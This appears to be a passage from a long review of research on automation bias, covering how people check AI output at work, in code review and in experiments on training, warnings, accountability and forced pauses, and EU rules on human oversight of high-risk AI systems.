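A larger survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) by Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues, collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Some said they lacked the time to think critically about the AI's output.

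These answers match the laboratory finding that self-confidence and time both matter, but they don't show that anyone accepted an error, because the survey didn't establish whether the AI's output was right in each example. People may also misremember their thinking, particularly if they pride themselves on being careful.

### Code review when AI writes most of the code

Software companies keep better records of checking than most workplaces do. A developer usually submits a code change as a "pull request", which a colleague can review, comment on and approve before it joins the main code. Someone reviewing a change written by AI is in a similar position to someone using a decision aid, because both can either accept the output or examine it.

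*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

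Human review did not keep up:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in the review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully and found nothing to criticise. But the median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so careful reading would have taken more time.

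The decline in review does not seem to come from special trust in AI-written code. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. They received about 9% more human comments after the target was set, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

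It is more likely that reviewers had too much code of every kind to check as before than that they simply trusted AI more than their colleagues. Greater trust in AI should have led them to examine its code less than their colleagues' code. This supports the idea that competing work reduces checking, but the comparison is not an experiment, because the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored and may have used AI more for certain kinds of change.

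### What flat revert rates can and cannot show

Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, often because the change caused a problem, so reverts would probably have become more common if weaker review had let through many more serious defects. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence about quality because merging depends partly on how strict the reviewers are.

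The revert rate is good evidence against a surge in obvious failures, but weaker evidence that review remained effective. A defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the whole change, and the developer may write a separate fix instead. Some defects cause no trouble for months, and others make the code harder to maintain without causing a failure.

The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall even as the number of reverts rises. In He and colleagues' models, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8. A group of developers with 20 reverts among 1,000 pull requests would then have 28 among 1,800. The share would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, but users might experience eight more failures.

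Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, faster than other work. AI may have introduced more bugs, or developers may have used it to clear a backlog of old ones, and He and colleagues could not tell which. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues call it only suggestive because they could not link fixes to the files the earlier change affected.

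The revert rate may also have stayed flat because the reviews that disappeared had rarely prevented serious defects, or because the automated reviewers caught most of what people used to catch. In either case, reviewing fewer changes would be a reasonable way to save time. The company could test this by planting known errors in some changes, as experimenters do, and counting how many reach the main code with and without human review.

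Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may come largely from a few prolific people whose work receives little review.

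*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing often received less scrutiny than core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from people. The agents' pull requests also merged faster, possibly because they were smaller in scope, so a quick merge is not a reliable sign that nobody checked the code.

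### Engineers who say they check more

Software engineers describe having to do more checking when they use AI tools. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI tools. They described heavier mental work and anxiety about being accountable for code that AI had written. To answer for the code, they had to understand it well enough to judge whether it was right.

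This can be true even though it seems to contradict the records that He and colleagues analysed. Those records show what happened after a developer submitted a change, but an engineer may do much of her checking earlier, when she reads and tests the AI's code alone. She can also do more checking in total while checking each change less. The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled, so more than twice as many received a human review as before, even though the share reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

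The interviews came from a different company, and 21 people are too few to show how common the experience is. Alami and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the engineers caught more errors. But the engineers would have to answer for the result, which gave them a reason to check that many laboratory participants lack. In the cost-benefit account, this makes an error worse for the person who could catch it. Experiments that hold people accountable for their decisions can test whether accountability improves checking or only increases worry.

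## Attempts to make people check more

Some remedies give people more reason to check, or a better time to do it, without making the check itself easier. In the cost-benefit formula, warning people about an aid's errors raises their estimate of how often it is wrong, and holding them accountable raises what they stand to lose from an error. A compulsory pause lowers the value of the attention that checking takes, because people have nothing else to do while they wait.

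Trials of these remedies also test why people over-rely on automated aids. Raising the stakes or giving people another reason to check should prevent many errors if people were skipping checks to save effort, but few if they were overloaded. If over-reliance happens mainly because checking is hard, it should be rare when checking takes only a glance.

### Seeing the aid fail in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared telling people that an aid can fail with letting them see it fail. They trained 24 engineering students on a simulated spacecraft life-support system and told them all that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults in training.

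The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Only told about failures | Also saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

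Seeing the aid fail increased checking and reduced omission errors, though students also opened about a third more readings when nothing was wrong. The groups were tiny, so the percentages depend on a few people. The test took place on the same day as the training, and the effect might not last for months.

The students who had only been warned did almost as well once the aid had missed a fault during the test. The main effect of this kind of training may be that people first see the aid fail where it does no harm. That would still be valuable in a hospital, where a doctor may never find out about the first danger her prescribing system misses.

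The training did not reduce commission errors. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid gave wrong diagnoses in training instead of missing faults. Students trained this way later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more when the aid reported no fault.

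People who see an aid fail seem to learn to doubt only the function that failed. A doctor who has seen the system miss an allergy may check drug lists more carefully but still accept a false kidney alert. This is sensible if the system's weaknesses differ between functions, but it means that training has to include each kind of failure.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected people more than its successes did. This fits the second life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not seen the aid fail before.

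### Warnings and instructions

Telling people about errors is much easier than staging them. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simple simulated flights, alone or in pairs. An aid announced events and told them what to do, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map in front of them were always right, so they could check the aid at a glance.

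One group of students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and a second learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The first group made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did reliably better than the others.

Skitka concludes that telling people they must verify had no effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. Compared with people told they could verify, those told they must made between about 0.4 more errors and 1.5 fewer, as a rough 95% range. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction also had no detectable effect. Adding a second crew member had no detectable effect either, though that person had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the flight.

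None of these measures changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Over-reliance probably caused nearly all of them, because in a companion experiment with 80 students, those without an aid missed an average of only 0.18 of six similar events, while those with one missed 2.44. Teaching may have helped only with commission errors because a wrong instruction gives people a definite moment to check, whereas they have to keep watching to notice that an instruction is missing.

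*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's results fit this claim if "prevented" means eliminated, since the best-informed students still followed more than two in six wrong instructions. But teaching students about the errors helped, reducing commission errors by about a third.

These students relied far too heavily on the aid, which shows that people can over-rely on an aid even when it is very easy to check. They were also steering by hand throughout, so multitasking may have been a cause.

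More checking does not always lead to better decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one. People could find these errors only by opening an applicant's page.

One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. In the first task, they opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in a control group given only basic instructions. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 in the control group. Most other measures of checking did not differ reliably.

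The people who read the warning did not choose better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants in both tasks, while the control group picked 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. But the people who read the warning rated their own decisions more highly, so an employer who asked only how confident they felt would have concluded that the warning worked.

The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since the control group already made more than four correct choices out of five. Romeo and Conti report that thorough checking in this experiment was linked to better decisions, but the correlation was modest (0.28 to 0.49 for the applicants' main and detailed pages), and people who are good at the task may check more.

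### Accountability

A person who must answer for a mistake has more to lose from missing it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a flight simulation in 2000, without making the aid easier to check. According to Kupfer and colleagues, participants held responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and made better decisions.

In another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used a decision aid to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

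The evidence from professionals is weaker. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports that accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect on airline pilots' performance. Pilots may already feel so accountable for a flight that an experimenter can add little to that feeling.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 summary of two experiments with students and pilots, reports that people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This comparison is based on whether people felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, and careful people may be more likely to feel that way.

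Kupfer and colleagues also tested a notice about responsibility. It cited European data protection law and told people they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. People who read it felt more responsible than the control group, but they showed no reliable increase in checking and did not choose better applicants.

The effect of accountability may depend on what people are accountable for. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which performance improved when people were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome. However, Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite a meta-analysis in which responsibility for the process worked better on easy tasks, while responsibility for the outcome worked better on difficult ones.

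Accountability can also lead people to manage the impression they make. If a hospital required its doctors to open the drug reference before accepting or overriding an alert, the log would show perfect checking even if nobody had read the page.

### Forced pauses and first judgements

Designers can also change when the advice appears. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick decisions to make people think. One made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, another made them answer before they saw it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

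The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, they had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested removing the wrong ingredient. People could catch the error by comparing the photograph with the list.

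The results for the three forcing functions did not differ reliably, and the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | The same AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Agreement that the task was difficult, out of 5 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
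| Agreement that the system was complex, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, although the AI's explanation was the same and no easier to check. So some people had been accepting errors they could have caught. Those forced to think still did much worse than people without the AI, who chose correctly for 49% of the same meals.

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also benefited less from good advice. The AI was right in three-quarters of the meals, and going by the figures in the table, accuracy on those meals was about 72% with an ordinary explanation and 67% with a forcing function. That 5-point loss on three-quarters of the meals almost cancelled out the 19-point gain on the quarter where the AI was wrong. Forcing functions would still make sense where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting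 a right one.

Choosing the best replacement as well was much harder. When the AI was wrong, people managed it for only 9% of meals with a forcing function, up from 3% with an ordinary explanation. The improvement was statistically reliable only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. People low in this trait improved nearly as much as the others on the simpler choice of what to remove. Forcing functions may therefore help most people with an easy judgement but only some with a hard one, although Buçinca and colleagues did not test this directly.

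More recent results suggest that forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The pause may not have helped because judging such a risk involves nothing like the missing ingredient, which people could find if they stopped to think.

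*AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which an AI showed some people only part of its solution, so that they had to work out the rest. They relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation. People who saw the complete solution, and so had more to check the answer against, relied on wrong answers least.

### Less load or more engagement

Lyell and Coiera's review found that the most effective remedies reduced cognitive load. Their later experiment, however, suggests that people need to put in more effort, because the students who missed errors showed lower cognitive load. Romeo and Conti also favour more effort, and call user engagement "the most feasible and impactful point of intervention". They argue this partly on the grounds that people who check more make fewer errors, but in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment a warning led people to check more without making better choices.

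The suggestions to reduce load and to increase engagement conflict less than they seem to, because a person can save effort on one part of a task and use it on another. If the kidney result appears beside the metformin alert, the doctor has less to search for and can think more about whether the alert is right.

Automating other work to reduce load is less promising, because a doctor may not use the freed attention for checking. In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, an aid took over some of the monitoring, but the students who had it found the work as difficult as those without it and steered no better, so there was no sign that it had freed any attention.

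The suggestions conflict when engaging people means giving extra work to someone already overloaded. If a doctor sees 60 alerts in a shift, a 30-second wait before each one adds up to half an hour. She might use the time to think on a quiet shift, but on a busy one she would probably turn to another patient and return to the alert less attentive than before. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that too much disruption can increase cognitive load, worsen performance and reduce trust.

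A hospital could use its records to decide which remedy to try. Doctors who accept wrong alerts without opening the patient's results may need a better reason to look. If they open the results but misjudge them, a clearer display or more training in the subject will probably help more than a warning or a pause.

### Rules about human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

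The experiments partly support the emphasis on awareness. In Skitka's experiment, teaching people about errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Kupfer and colleagues' participants did not check more when told they had a legal duty to verify. A doctor who knows about automation bias and the power to override an alert may still lack the time to check whether the alert is right.

Hondrich and Ruschemeier therefore propose a stricter minimum. Human involvement should count as meaningful only if the system's output can be checked, the user is able to check it and the working conditions allow it. Writing in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, they also criticised European law for regulating decision aids much less strictly than fully automated decisions when the risks are comparable.

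Their example of a system that fails this standard is COMPAS, software that assesses risk for American courts. It used more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant, but not the severity of the crime, and the judges did not know this. A judge needed to know about the omission to check the score properly, because if she assumed that the score already reflected severity, she would probably leave severity out of her own assessment.

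The claim that the weakest of the three conditions sets the limit is harder to defend. Hondrich and Ruschemeier support it with studies in which changing the system, the user or the context affected automation bias. But one would expect the same results if the effects of the three conditions simply added up.

The maze experiments seem to fit the additive account better, because higher pay and a drawn route each reduced over-reliance in the same large mazes. However, some people may have lacked motivation while others lacked a usable way to check, so each change may have removed the weakest link for a different group. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to test whether the same person benefits from both changes.

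The proposal is useful even if the weakest-link claim is wrong, because a regulator can test whether people can check a system in practice. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that companies deliberately put errors into their systems and point out the ones users miss. A regulator could also plant errors before approving a system, then count how many of them ordinary staff catch under their normal workload and how much good advice they reject. If hardly anyone catches the errors, the main effect of appointing a human overseer is to give people someone to blame. Hondrich and Ruschemeier warn that this lets manufacturers and the organisations using the system avoid responsibility for its failures.
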